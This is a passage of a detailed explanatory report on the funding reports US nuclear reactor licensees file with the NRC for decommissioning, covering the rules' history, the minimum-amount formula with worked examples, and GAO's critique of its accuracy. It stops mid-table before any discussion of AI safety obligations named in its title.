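# Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Reports to the NRC, and Whether AI Safety Obligations Could Be Reported the Same Way

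## What decommissioning funding is and why licensees report on it

Nuclear decommissioning means taking a reactor out of service and reducing its radioactivity until the authorities can end its licence. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, requires the licensee (the company or public body that holds the licence) to do this work and pay for it. Licensees build up the money while their reactors run, mostly in trust funds separate from their other assets. At least once every two years, they report to the NRC on whether the money is on track to reach the amount NRC rules require.

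Andrea Kock, who directs the NRC office whose staff review the reports, counted 94 operating reactors with about $84 billion in their funds at the end of 2024, and 23 reactors in decommissioning with about $11.5 billion (*Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, 2026). That averages roughly $900 million for each operating reactor and $500 million for each one in decommissioning, where some of the money has already been spent.

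### What the money has to cover

*Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), defines decommissioning as the licensee safely removing a site from service and reducing the remaining radioactivity to a level at which the NRC can end the licence and release the property, either for any use or under restrictions. The restricted option came later, since the NRC's first detailed decommissioning rules, published in the Federal Register (1988), allowed only release for unrestricted use. Two commenters had called that requirement too strict, while four had asked the NRC to ensure that sites would be fit for unrestricted use.

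The definition excludes much of what an outsider would count as closing a nuclear plant. The NRC treated removing and disposing of spent fuel, the used uranium fuel that stays highly radioactive, as part of operating the plant. It also left out demolishing non-radioactive buildings, unless ending the licence requires it, and left non-radioactive hazardous waste to other agencies. Converting the plant to another nuclear use does not count either, since the site stays under licence. An uncontaminated cooling tower can therefore still be standing when the NRC ends the licence, and a licensee whose fund fully meets the NRC's requirement may need more money for the spent fuel and for clearing the land.

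A reactor stops earning revenue when it shuts down, but most of the decommissioning bill comes afterward. The licensee may dismantle the plant promptly or leave it in monitored storage while the radioactivity decays (SAFSTOR), which can delay some of the bill by years or decades. A company that had planned to pay out of the plant's revenue would by then have none, and might no longer exist. NRC rules therefore aim for the fund to be sufficient by the time the licensee expects to stop operating permanently, whether it pays in advance or by instalments. The rules also cover reactors that close early, when the fund has had less time to grow. Kock notes that the NRC decides case by case how long those licensees may take to collect the rest.

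### How the reporting duty came about

In July 1977 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, and others petitioned the NRC for a rule on decommissioning funding. The agency announced a review of its policy in 1978, proposed a rule in 1985 and published the final version on 27 June 1988. The rule required licensees to certify that they had provided, or would provide, at least a minimum amount for decommissioning, set by a formula based on the reactor's type and power.

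The NRC granted that decommissioning was "not an imminent health and safety problem", but argued that the industry was maturing, more reactors would close, and late or careless planning could mean higher radiation doses, more waste and more contaminated sites. Some of the 143 organisations and individuals who commented saw no need for the rule. One argued that nothing in the experience with power reactors showed that harm would follow without it. Another argued that state utility commissions already regulated decommissioning methods, so the NRC should step in only for safety. The first objection had some merit, since the agency was reasoning largely about future closures. The NRC also had administrative reasons for the rule. Settling each closure separately had led to inconsistent treatment of licensees, and the agency expected this method to occupy more and more staff as closures multiplied.

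The 1988 rule required licensees to secure money for decommissioning, and the NRC added regular reporting ten years later because the way Americans paid for electricity was expected to change. Under traditional regulation, a rate-setting authority lets a utility charge its customers the reasonable and prudent costs of supplying power, including decommissioning. This gives the utility a dependable source of money for its fund, whatever the market price of electricity. A merchant plant, whose owner sells power at market prices, has no such source. In *Financial Assurance Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Power Reactors* (1998), the NRC explained that it was acting in anticipation of deregulation, which could leave decommissioning funds without regulatory oversight. If no commission examined what an owner collected and set aside, the NRC would have to review the figures itself. The rule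 took effect in November 1998, and the first reports were due on 31 March 1999.

Most of the argument over that rule concerned who could still count on customers to pay. A draft definition classed city-owned utilities and other public power agencies as safe because they set their own rates. A commenter objected that customers in a competitive market might not pay those rates, and the NRC agreed that an agency that lost its exclusive territory might not recover its costs. Another commenter wanted the NRC to prefer one funding method, a "non-bypassable" charge, which a government authority obliges customers to pay towards decommissioning. The NRC declined to impose a single method, saying this would encroach on other regulators. There was also a warning that owners who lost their status as electric utilities might have to provide the whole sum up front, and that plants might close early if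 their owners could not.

The third step, a 2011 rule, concerned what the NRC calls legacy sites. These are facilities with complex problems whose owners cannot finish decommissioning them for technical or financial reasons. The NRC (2011) traced the rule to a 2003 staff analysis and to events in 2005 and 2006, when the operators of several nuclear plants reported unmonitored leaks of radioactive liquid, mainly water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In some cases the licensee had not recognised the leak until years after it apparently began. An NRC task force concluded that the levels measured so far posed no health hazard. However, slow leaks into soil and groundwater can greatly raise the cost of decommissioning, and a licensee that does not know of the contamination cannot set money aside for it.

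The 2011 rule therefore required licensees to limit contamination during operation, survey for it underground where necessary, and keep the results with their decommissioning records. It also expanded the reporting requirements for reactors that had already closed. Their licensees now had to report each year what they had spent, what remained in the fund and what the remaining work would cost, and give more information about the cost of managing spent fuel. The NRC required compliance with the new reporting provisions by 31 March 2013.

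### What reasonable assurance means, and who controls the money

The legal test behind all three rules is "reasonable assurance" that funds will be available for decommissioning. The NRC's central regulation on the subject, *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, defines this for power reactors as a series of steps: the licensee certifies an amount no lower than the minimum, adjusts it every year for rising costs, covers it by an approved method such as a trust fund or a guarantee, and reports on its progress. A licensee can take these steps without holding the full sum in cash, because the regulation lets it pay in over the reactor's life and count a limited amount of future investment earnings.

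Kock writes that the certified minimum amounts assure the bulk of the funds but "do not represent the actual cost of plant decommissioning". A licensee may instead base its certification on a detailed estimate for its own site, which she considers more accurate, as long as the estimate is not below the minimum. When the NRC finds reasonable assurance, it has found that a licensee covers the required amount on permitted assumptions, but that amount may not pay for all of the decommissioning.

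The NRC also does not decide where the money comes from. State public utility commissions and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set rates. They determine how much a rate-regulated owner may collect from customers for decommissioning and so, in practice, how quickly deposits reach the fund. Section 50.75 says that the NRC's requirements are additional to those of the rate regulators and that other agencies should not set rates from them alone. In 1998, after several commenters raised the point, the NRC stated that it had neither the intention nor the authority to infringe on state ratemaking.

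The NRC did keep the power to review how fast a licensee is accumulating money. It may then take further action, alone or with FERC and the state commission, including changing the licensee's schedule of deposits. The regulation leaves open what would happen if the NRC ordered faster deposits and a state commission refused to let the utility raise the money from its customers. This particular conflict does not arise for a merchant plant, because the NRC has only the owner to deal with. For the same reason, the owner must normally back an instalment fund with a guarantee or some other assurance.

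### What goes into the report

Each licensee of an operating reactor reports on every reactor, or part of a reactor, that it owns, so that the holder of a minority share accounts for its own portion of the cost. The regulation lists seven items as the minimum contents:

1. The amount of money the licensee needs under the NRC's rules, which is the minimum amount or a higher figure from a site-specific cost estimate.
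2. The amount in the fund at the end of the previous calendar year.
3. A schedule of the annual amounts that the licensee has still to collect.
4. The assumptions behind its projections: how fast decommissioning costs will rise, what the fund will earn, and any other rates it has used.
5. Any contracts under which customers have promised to pay towards decommissioning. The NRC accepts these only if the customers must pay whether or not the reactor is running.
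6. Any change since the last report in the licensee's method of providing assurance.
7. Any material change to the trust agreements.

If an item does not apply, the licensee should state as much, which lets the NRC's reviewers tell an omission from a nil return.

The first two items make this an adequacy report because they let the NRC compare the resources held with the required amount, which it could not do from a statement of contributions or spending alone. A fund in mid-life will often hold less than the required amount, which is permitted. The third, fourth and fifth items show how the licensee expects to close the gap, so that a reader can question the assumptions. The last two disclose changes in the funding arrangements, such as a switch from one kind of guarantee to another, that a reader could miss if the balance looked healthy.

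Reports are due by 31 March and describe the position at the end of the preceding calendar year. For most operating reactors the interval is two years. The regulation shortens it to one year where the risk of a gap is higher or the time to repair it is shorter:

- the plant is within five years of the projected end of its operation;
- conditions have changed so that it will close within five years, before its licence runs out;
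- it has already closed before the end of its licensed life;
- it is involved in a merger or an acquisition.

About five years before the projected end of operation, the licensee also submits a preliminary cost estimate that includes an up-to-date assessment of the main factors that could change the cost.

The two-year interval can delay the reporting of losses. The reports that licensees owed by 31 March 2025 gave balances at 31 December 2024, and an owner in none of the four annual categories owes its next report by 31 March 2027. If its fund lost heavily in January 2025, the owner could go more than two years without having to report the loss. In the meantime it must still adjust the required amount every year, but it does not have to submit a routine report to the NRC with the adjustment.

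Once a reactor is in decommissioning, the report becomes annual and falls under a different regulation, 10 CFR 50.82. According to Kock, the licensee states what it has spent in the past year and in total, what remains in the fund, and what other assurance it relies on. It also estimates the cost of finishing the work and explains any difference between the year's actual and expected costs. If the remaining money, with permitted earnings and other assurance, does not cover the cost of completion, the report must include additional assurance to cover the shortfall. The licensee therefore still compares its funding with a required amount, but that amount now comes from an estimate of the remaining work instead of the formula.

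### Proposals that could change the duty

The two-year reporting interval has been in place since 1998. The NRC's *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning* (2022) proposed requirements for plants moving from operation to decommissioning that would relax in four steps as the radiological risk fell. Another NRC document on this transition is worded as a final rule, but the wording alone does not show that the commissioners adopted it. Whether or not the proposal would have changed the reporting calendar, no change had taken effect by February 2026. Kock gives the interval for operating reactors as two years, and her history of the reporting duty, which covers 1988, 1998 and 2011, lists nothing later.

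A wider revision is now under way. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and issue the final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the resulting rules, many of which affect Part 50, which contains section 50.75. One of them, the Sunset Rule, was complete on 8 January 2026. Four weeks later, Kock still described the reporting duty as it had been before.

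Three NRC final rules from the autumn of 2026 cover subjects other than decommissioning funds. In October the agency finalised a rule on the use of data from federal demonstration reactors, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. A rule on contested licensing hearings followed on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The agency published the third, on its reactor safety advisory committee, on 17 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

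On 16 July, the NRC (2026) published a package of proposed changes to reactor licensing and siting. It would let certain new reactors use a design-specific cost estimate lower than the minimum in section 50.75, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The law firm Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) describes the purpose as accommodating reactors other than large light-water ones, the water-cooled type for which the NRC wrote the formula for that minimum. Owners of such reactors would then base the first item in the report, the required amount, on their own estimate, and the formula would not set a minimum.

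The 1 September edition of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version of that package. It gave 31 March 2027 for a second rule, on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, which the NRC had not yet proposed. Both dates are after the order's deadline.

The NRC has included the same reporting requirement in Part 53, a new licensing route for commercial reactors that it published as a final rule on 30 March 2026. Part 53 is a voluntary alternative to the older parts (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). A licensee that uses it must report on the same seven items at least every two years, by 31 March, and every year in the same cases as under the existing rule (eCFR, *§ 53.1060 Reporting and recordkeeping requirements*).

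## How the minimum amount is calculated

The first item in a funding status report is the amount the licensee needs. For 90 of the 94 operating reactors covered by the 2025 reports, this came from a formula in section 50.75(c). The formula starts with a base amount, which is an estimate of what it would have cost to decommission a reactor of that type and size in January 1986. The licensee then multiplies the base amount by a factor for the growth of costs since that date:

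**minimum amount = base amount × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)**

L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and waste burial as multiples of their January 1986 levels. If L is 3.4, labour costs 3.4 times what it did then. In January 1986 each equalled 1, and so did the whole factor, because the three weights add up to 1. The NRC requires an adjustment "at least equal to" this factor, so a licensee may use a higher one.

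### The base amount

The base amount depends on the reactor's type and its thermal power, P, which is the heat it produces, measured in megawatts thermal (MWt). A plant turns only about a third of that heat into electricity, so P is roughly three times the electrical output that news reports usually give.

The formula covers pressurized water reactors (PWRs) and boiling water reactors (BWRs). In a PWR, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and the hot water heats a separate circuit whose steam drives the turbine. In a BWR, the water boils inside the reactor and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

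| Thermal power | PWR base amount | BWR base amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 MWt or more | $105 million | $135 million |
| 1,200 to 3,400 MWt | $(75 + 0.0088P) million | $(104 + 0.009P) million |
| Below 1,200 MWt | $85.56 million | $114.8 million |

A BWR needs more money than a PWR partly because its steam carries radioactive material into the turbine and the equipment around it. The radioactive waste inventory used for the formula includes a 1,663-tonne turbine for the BWR but no turbine for the PWR. The underlying estimates also put staff labour at about $35 million for a BWR and $18 million for a PWR, in 1986 dollars.

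The base amount rises modestly with a reactor's power. A 1,700 MWt PWR has a base amount only about 14 percent lower than a 3,400 MWt PWR, which has twice the power. Above 3,400 MWt, the base amount stops rising. Below 1,200 MWt, it stops falling, because the licensee must calculate as if the reactor produced 1,200 MWt. This lower limit would make the base amount high relative to the power of the small reactors that several companies now want to build, and the NRC's contractors do not expect the formula to apply directly to these reactors.

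### Where L, E and B come from

The NRC publishes instructions for the adjustment in NUREG-1307, *Report on Waste Burial Charges*, which it revises periodically. Short and Toyooka (2025) prepared Revision 20 at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the reports due in March 2025. The tables and worked examples used here come from their earlier draft, which the NRC released for comment in November 2024. Calculations with the draft's burial values give the same amounts that the NRC later calculated for individual reactors.

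The weights are the shares of each kind of cost in the 1986 estimates. Labour made up 64 percent of the total for the PWR and 66 percent for the BWR, energy made up 14 and 12 percent, and burial made up 22 percent for both. The NRC averaged the two sets of shares to get a single formula.

**The labour factor (L)** also covers materials and services, such as containers, insurance and supplies, on the assumption that their prices rise as fast as wages. Licensees calculate it from the Employment Cost Index, which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes separately for the Northeast, South, Midwest and West. The BLS reset the index to 100 in December 2005, so licensees multiply the value of L at that date by the current index and divide by 100. In the Northeast, L was 2.16 in 2005 and the index was 165.0 in early 2024, which gives 2.16 × 165.0 / 100, or 3.56.

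The **energy factor (E)** combines the growth in BLS producer prices for industrial electricity, which runs the site during decommissioning, and light fuel oil, which stands in for the diesel that trucks and heavy equipment burn. The weights for electricity and fuel oil are 0.58 and 0.42 for a PWR, and 0.54 and 0.46 for a BWR. The rule refers to regional data for both energy and labour, but a single value of E for each reactor type fits the NRC's 2024 amounts in all four regions.

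No general price index covers the burial of radioactive waste, so the contractor calculates the **waste burial factor (B)** directly. It starts with a fixed inventory of the low-level waste from dismantling a model reactor, including contaminated pipes, concrete, filters and most of the reactor vessel. The inventory lists each component's weight, volume, radioactivity and number of shipments. The contractor prices the waste at a disposal site's current rates, adds taxes and fees, and divides the total by the cost of burying the same waste at the Washington State site in 1986.

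B varies far more between reactors than L or E, because federal law makes each state responsible for its own low-level waste and lets states form regional groups, called compacts, to share a disposal site. The site in South Carolina accepts waste only from its own compact, and the one in Washington State only from its own and one neighbouring compact. A site in Texas serves Texas and Vermont, and takes waste from other states at a higher price. A fourth site, at Clive in Utah, belongs to no compact and accepts waste from anywhere in the country, but only Class A, the least hazardous of the three classes that can routinely be buried near the surface.

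Most reactors are in states without a compact site. For these reactors, the contractor assumes that Class A waste goes to Utah and that the more radioactive Classes B and C go to Texas. The 2023 reports used this assumption for 71 of the 93 operating reactors.

### A worked example: Point Beach Unit 1

Point Beach Unit 1 is a PWR in Wisconsin with a thermal power of 1,800 MWt, so its base amount is 75 + (0.0088 × 1,800), or $90.84 million. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* lists the unit's minimum at the end of 2024 as $483,461,518, about 5.322 times the base amount.

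A reader can work out the L and E behind this result, which the NRC's table does not list, from the table's other rows. Large PWRs in the Midwest and the South that use the same burial assumption differ only in L. Their minimum amounts are $558,822,758 and $549,406,988, so L must be 0.138 higher in the Midwest. The BLS publishes its labour index to one decimal place, and only one pair of values close to those of early 2024 gives exactly that difference: 163.7 for the Midwest and 165.0 for the South. L is therefore 3.405 in the Midwest and 3.267 in the South. With L and B known, the rest of the factor gives an E of 2.922.

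The calculation for Point Beach is then:

| Cost | Weight | Growth since 1986 | Weight × growth | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.65 | 3.405 | 2.213 | $201.05 million |
| Energy | 0.13 | 2.922 | 0.380 | $34.50 million |
| Waste burial | 0.22 | 12.405 | 2.729 | $247.91 million |
| Total | 1.00 | | 5.322 | $483.46 million |

The same rows also confirm the reactor's power. Dividing the large Midwestern PWRs' minimum by their $105 million base gives the same factor of 5.322. Dividing Point Beach's minimum by that factor gives $90.84 million, which is the base amount for exactly 1,800 MWt.

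Burial was 22 percent of the cost in 1986 and is now 51 percent of Point Beach's minimum, because burial charges have risen more than twelvefold while labour costs have a little more than tripled. A 10 percent error in the burial factor, B, would now change the minimum by about $25 million, compared with $3.5 million for the same percentage error in the energy factor, E.

A licensee's own figure can differ slightly from the NRC's. Southern Nuclear's *Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding* gave $523.63 million for Farley Unit 1 in Alabama, about $1.3 million above the NRC's amount. One likely reason is that the two calculations used indexes from different dates. The previous year's *Vogtle 4 Decommissioning Financial Assurance Report* combined a labour index for the fourth quarter of 2023 with energy indexes for September. Energy prices can change a good deal within a year. E for a PWR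 fell from 3.373 in March 2024 to 2.922 in the NRC's year-end amounts, mostly because of fuel oil.

### Why Vogtle needs more than Comanche Peak

Vogtle Unit 1 in Georgia and Comanche Peak Unit 1 in Texas are both PWRs above 3,400 MWt, so their calculations start from $105 million. The BLS places Georgia and Texas in the South, so the two plants have the same labor factor (L) and energy factor (E). The NRC nevertheless puts Vogtle's minimum at $549.4 million and Comanche Peak's at $416.5 million.

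The whole gap comes from waste burial. Georgia has no compact site, so Vogtle's B is 12.405. Comanche Peak can send all its waste to the Texas site at the price for members, which gives a B of 6.650. The effect on the minimum is:

$105 million × 0.22 × (12.405 − 6.650) = $132,940,500

This is the difference between the two amounts in the NRC's table, to the dollar. It comes entirely from prices, because the contractor assumes the same inventory of waste for both reactors. The Texas site charges its members $100 per cubic foot for Class A waste before surcharges, while the Utah site quoted $198 before tax for oversize debris, which covers many of a PWR's components. Vogtle's Class B and C waste would also go to Texas, but the state adds fees of 31.25 percent for non-members, and the contractor assumes another 20 percent in fees and taxes.

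A licensee in a compact also has some choice over its B. It may assume that all its waste goes to the compact's site, or that most of it goes to Utah and the rest to the compact's site. The NRC's guidance leaves the licensee to decide which best represents its situation. The burial factors for a PWR show how much can depend on this:

| Where the waste goes | B in 2022 | B in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No compact site: Utah and Texas | 13.711 | 12.405 |
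| Texas site only | 6.650 | 6.650 |
| Texas site and Utah | 12.229 | 10.923 |
| South Carolina site only | 38.742 | 39.197 |
| South Carolina site and Utah | 14.067 | 12.813 |
| Washington site only | 10.013 | 13.260 |
| Washington site and Utah | 10.526 | 9.471 |

Catawba Unit 1 in South Carolina has a minimum of $558.8 million, which matches the combined route. If its licensee had assumed that all the waste would stay in South Carolina, the minimum would have been about $1.17 billion. The cheaper assumption is reasonable, since Catawba can use the Utah site and its owner would have every reason to do so. But it lowers the minimum by about $610 million, and it relies on sending waste, decades from now, to a site that South Carolina does not control.

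### Why the minimum can fall

The minimum can fall from one report to the next, even though wages usually rise. Energy prices and burial charges can both fall, and burial charges now affect the minimum enough to outweigh wage growth. In its notice of the *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (2025), the NRC said the minimum amounts would probably be lower on average than those licensees had reported in 2023.

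B fell mainly because most of the Utah site's prices dropped by about 13.5 percent. Short and Toyooka calculated that, for reactors without a compact site, this reduced the estimated cost of burial by 9.5 percent for a PWR and 5.2 percent for a BWR. For a large PWR such as Vogtle, the fall in B lowers the minimum by about $30 million, before any change in wages or energy prices. A fund with the same balance would then look closer to its target, although the plant had not changed.

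The Utah prices, which affect the minimum for most of the country's reactors, come from a quote that the site's owner, EnergySolutions, gives to the NRC's contractor. Short and Toyooka note that Utah's regulator does not review or approve these fees. The quote also leaves out volume discounts, which they describe as potentially substantial, so a licensee with a lot of waste might pay less than the formula assumes.

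In Washington State, by contrast, burial costs rose by about a third in two years. Columbia Generating Station, a large BWR there, uses only the Washington disposal site. Its burial cost factor, B, rose from 8.571 to 11.274, which added about $80 million to its minimum. The state limits the site operator's annual revenue, so charges per shipment can vary sharply with the amount of waste the operator expects to receive.

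A later revision could lower B further. Some of the rubble from a dismantled plant is so weakly radioactive that the NRC has allowed licensees to send it to hazardous-waste sites and, in a few cases, to municipal landfills. Revision 20 does not include prices for this option, but the NRC planned to study it for Revision 21.

### Using a site-specific estimate instead

In the 2025 reports, the NRC counted four site-specific estimates that replaced the minimum. It marked three of them, those for Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania and the two Diablo Canyon reactors in California. The fourth is evidently for Fermi Unit 2 in Michigan, because that reactor's required amount is almost twice what the formula gives for a large boiling water reactor in the Midwest.

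| Reactor | Site-specific estimate | Formula amount, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | $921.0 million | about $550 million |
| Diablo Canyon 1 | $1,384.4 million | at most $570 million |
| Diablo Canyon 2 | $1,287.4 million | at most $570 million |
| Fermi 2 | $1,375.7 million | $696.9 million |

The obvious disadvantage is the higher target. It made little difference for Diablo Canyon and Fermi, because each reactor's fund already held more than its estimate. Diablo Canyon's licensee would have needed a preliminary cost estimate anyway, because both of the plant's reactors were close to their expected shutdown dates.

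Certifying a site-specific estimate can allow the licensee to count investment earnings for longer. NRC rules normally let it assume that the fund will grow by up to 2 percent a year after allowing for rising costs. If it certifies the formula amount, it can count this growth until the reactor shuts down, plus a partial credit for the first seven years of dismantling. If it certifies a site-specific estimate that includes a period of safe storage, it can count the growth through storage and dismantling until the licence ends. For a reactor that will be in storage for decades, the extra growth can outweigh the higher target.

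The NRC projected that Beaver Valley 1's fund would reach $414.9 million by shutdown, less than half of the estimated decommissioning cost and well below the formula amount of about $550 million. The seven-year credit would not have closed the gap to the formula amount, because the licensee would still need roughly $510 million at shutdown if it spent the money in equal yearly instalments.

A licensee that uses a site-specific estimate can also count growth during storage. At 2 percent a year, $414.9 million would reach $921 million in a little over 40 years if the licensee spent nothing. But it would have to pay to prepare and guard the closed plant, so it would need more time or more money. The NRC allows up to 60 years for decommissioning. Its staff took earnings after shutdown into account when they reviewed the reports, and Kock reported no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors.

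A licensee that expects decommissioning to cost less than the minimum must still certify the minimum. The four estimates all exceed the formula amount, but they are limited evidence about other plants because the rule would have excluded any lower estimates.

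## How well the formula matches decommissioning costs

For nearly every operating reactor, the required amount in the funding status report comes from the formula. If the formula underestimates the cost, a fund can meet the NRC's requirement and still be too small. Auditors and researchers have compared formula amounts with detailed estimates and the costs of completed projects. The formula amounts were usually too low, in one case by more than half, but sometimes about right or too high.

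### Two engineering studies, adjusted for prices

The base amounts come from two studies by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to *Overview of NRC's Reevaluation of Decommissioning Funding Requirement, 10 CFR Part 50.75*, a public meeting presentation by Pittiglio and Short (2011). The June 1978 study estimated the cost of dismantling a PWR, using the Trojan plant in Oregon as its model. The June 1980 study did the same for a BWR, using what is now Columbia Generating Station in Washington State. Engineers had by then dismantled only small research and development reactors, so neither study could draw on experience of dismantling a large commercial plant. The laboratory later restated both estimates in 1986 dollars for the 1988 rule.

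The yearly adjustment multiplies these old estimates by changes in prices. It can account for rising wages or a more expensive disposal site, but it cannot correct a wrong quantity. *Assessment of the Adequacy of the 10 CFR 50.75(c) Minimum Decommissioning Fund* (Short, Bierschbach and colleagues, 2012), the same laboratory's re-evaluation of the formula for the NRC, found that the original PWR study had allowed for 520 person-years of labour. Connecticut Yankee, a PWR that closed in 1996, took about 3,600 person-years to decommission, and Maine Yankee took about 2,500. Because the adjustment multiplies the cost of 520 person-years by a wage index, the error grows in proportion to wages. The adjustment also does not add costs that the studies left out, such as property taxes, the removal of contaminated soil and the final radiation survey.

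Indexing can also move a reasonable estimate away from the true cost. Trojan's owner reported decommissioning costs of $207.6 million in 1997 dollars, and the formula for 1997 gives $191.2 million, about 8 percent too low. Short and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010 dollars. They raised the actual cost by 3.5 percent a year, to $323.8 million, while the formula gave $371.1 million, about 15 percent too high. The plant and the work were the same in both comparisons, but the burial factor, B, had risen from 3.112 to 8.035. Trojan's burial bill was far smaller than the formula implied ($20.4 million against $184.1 million in 2010 dollars), largely because Washington State caps the disposal site's annual revenue.

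The laboratory updated both studies in 1995 and 1996, using newer methods such as removing a steam generator in one piece. The NRC did not change the formula in response.

### GAO's comparison of 12 reactors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the formula at the request of Representative Edward Markey. Its report, *Nuclear Regulation* (2012), compared formula amounts with licensees' site-specific cost estimates for 12 of the 104 reactors then operating. GAO used these 12 because it could obtain both figures for the same year, and it identified them only by number.

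| Reactor | Year | Formula amount ($ million) | Site-specific estimate ($ million) | Formula as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 474.2 | 836.5 | 57% |
| 4 | 2008 | 345.5 | 538.0 | 64% |
| 5 | 2008 | 345.5 | 488.0 | 71% |
| 6 | 2008 | 384.7 | 504.1 | 76% |
| 7 | 2008 | 554.2 | 725.3 | 76% |
| 11 | 2002 | 354.7 | 420.1 | 84% |
| 2 | 2010 | 447.3 | 525.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 2010 | 616.3 | 710.5 | 87% |
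| 12 | 2002 | 354.7 | 390.1 | 91% |
| 8 | 2008 | 503.4 | 499.0 | 101% |
| 10 | 2006 | 478.2 | 468.8 | 102% |
| 9 | 2008 | 520.9 | 506.1 | 103% |

For five reactors the formula covered 57 to 76 percent of the licensee's site-specific estimate, and for the other seven it covered 84 to 103 percent. GAO left out of those estimates any cost that the formula does not cover, so spent fuel does not explain the gaps. The formula exceeded the estimate by at most $15 million, at Reactor 9, but fell short by as much as $362 million, at Reactor 1.

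Any formula that uses so few facts about a plant can produce the same amount for reactors with different estimated costs. Reactors 4 and 5 both had a formula amount of $345.5 million in 2008, but their licensees' estimates were $50 million apart. Reactors 11 and 12 also shared a formula amount, and their estimates differed by $30 million.

GAO chose its 12 reactors because their data were available, so the sample cannot establish how often the formula falls short across the fleet. Eight of the 12 estimates were made less than seven years before the original licence was due to expire, so older reactors were probably over-represented. The site-specific figures are also forecasts, and the licensees made them. Still, large gaps were evidently not limited to these 12 reactors. The NRC's inspector general, the agency's internal auditor, had compared formula and site-specific estimates for 34 reactors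 and found site-specific figures up to $312 million higher.

GAO also rated the formula against its cost-estimating guide. The formula substantially met the guide's standards for credibility and documentation, but only partially met those for comprehensiveness and accuracy. GAO could not work out from the NRC's records how the formula was mathematically derived. It also questioned the 25 percent that the NRC had added for contingencies. The NRC attributed this percentage to Department of Energy guidance for large construction projects, but GAO found that the guidance listed it for small ones.

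### The dispute over "the bulk" of the cost

In 1988 the NRC described the formula amount as a reference level, meant to ensure that licensees were planning early for "the bulk of the funds necessary for a safe decommissioning". It never claimed that the formula would give the full cost. GAO complained that the NRC had not defined "bulk", so nobody could tell whether the formula was working as intended. The 12 formula amounts ranged from 57 to 103 percent of the corresponding cost estimates, and GAO doubted that all of them could reasonably count as the bulk. It recommended that the NRC define the term.

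R.W. Borchardt, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected the recommendation in a letter of 26 March 2012, which GAO printed with its findings. He argued that the formula was only one part of a system and was "not intended to provide a cost estimate". He saw little use for a precise figure early in a plant's life, when the work was decades away and its cost uncertain. He said the plant-specific estimate that a licensee must submit about five years before shutdown could provide accuracy.

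GAO replied that it had not asked for a precise definition. It also maintained that the formula was a cost estimate, because the NRC treats the result as the minimum needed to decommission a reactor and uses it to decide whether a licensee has given reasonable assurance.

Markey pursued the point in a letter to the NRC on 7 May 2012, noting that the agency's own guidance discussed the formula amount under the heading "Decommissioning Cost Estimates". Allison Macfarlane, the agency's new chairman, repeated in her July reply that the late estimate was the one meant to be accurate, and added that there had been enough money for the required decommissioning of every power reactor shut down so far (Macfarlane 2012). She also acknowledged that the formula left out property taxes and the cost of cleaning contaminated soil.

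The NRC had a good argument for estimating costs late, because nobody in 1985 could have known what a disposal site would charge in 2025, and a late estimate can account for contamination the licensee has since discovered. But a late estimate may leave too little time to raise the money. Reactor 1 in GAO's table was five years from the end of its original licence when its licensee put the cost at $362 million above the formula amount. If its fund had held only the formula amount, the licensee would have needed about $72 million a year until shutdown, before counting investment earnings. Licence renewal gives many owners another 20 years, and nine of the 12 reactors had already received it, but GAO pointed out that the same gap could reappear a few years before the new closing date.

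The NRC also has limited power to close the gap sooner. *Staff Findings on the Table of Minimum Amounts Required to Demonstrate Decommissioning* (Leeds, 2013), the agency's review of the formula, notes that the NRC can change a licensee's schedule of deposits but cannot use that power to demand more than the regulation requires. Until the late estimate arrives, the formula amount is normally the most the NRC can insist on.

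If a reactor closes early, its site-specific cost estimate can arrive as late as two years after shutdown. Rancho Seco, a California PWR, closed in June 1989 after a public referendum, having run for the equivalent of less than six years at full power. Its owner, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, had not collected enough money to dismantle it. The district planned to keep the plant in storage until 2008 while it built up the fund, but it was able to start dismantling in 1997 because a disposal site in Utah would take the waste at a lower price. Macfarlane cited Rancho Seco as a success, but that success depended on the owner's ability to keep collecting money after the plant closed.

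That matters for merchant plants, whose owners cannot turn to ratepayers. Leeds made the same claim as Macfarlane about past closures, but he also reported that the four large plants whose costs the laboratory had studied all belonged to utilities with access to ratepayers' money. No large merchant plant had completed decommissioning by then, so the NRC's record, though good evidence about rate-regulated owners, was weak evidence about other owners.

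In March 2014, NRC officials eventually told GAO that "bulk" meant the low end of the range of decommissioning costs, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. This definition sets a lower standard than the word suggests. The low end of a range covers most of a reactor's cost only if the range is narrow. Radiological costs at the four completed plants ran from $323.8 million to $918.5 million in 2010 dollars, so an amount equal to the lowest would have covered about 35 percent of the highest.

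### What completed projects cost

Completed projects test the formula better than estimates do, provided the comparison includes only the work the formula is meant to cover. Short and colleagues compared the radiological costs with the formula amount for three of the four plants, all of them PWRs. The table gives both in millions of 2010 dollars, with some of their categories combined.

| Cost | Connecticut Yankee, actual | Formula | Maine Yankee, actual | Formula | Trojan, actual | Formula |
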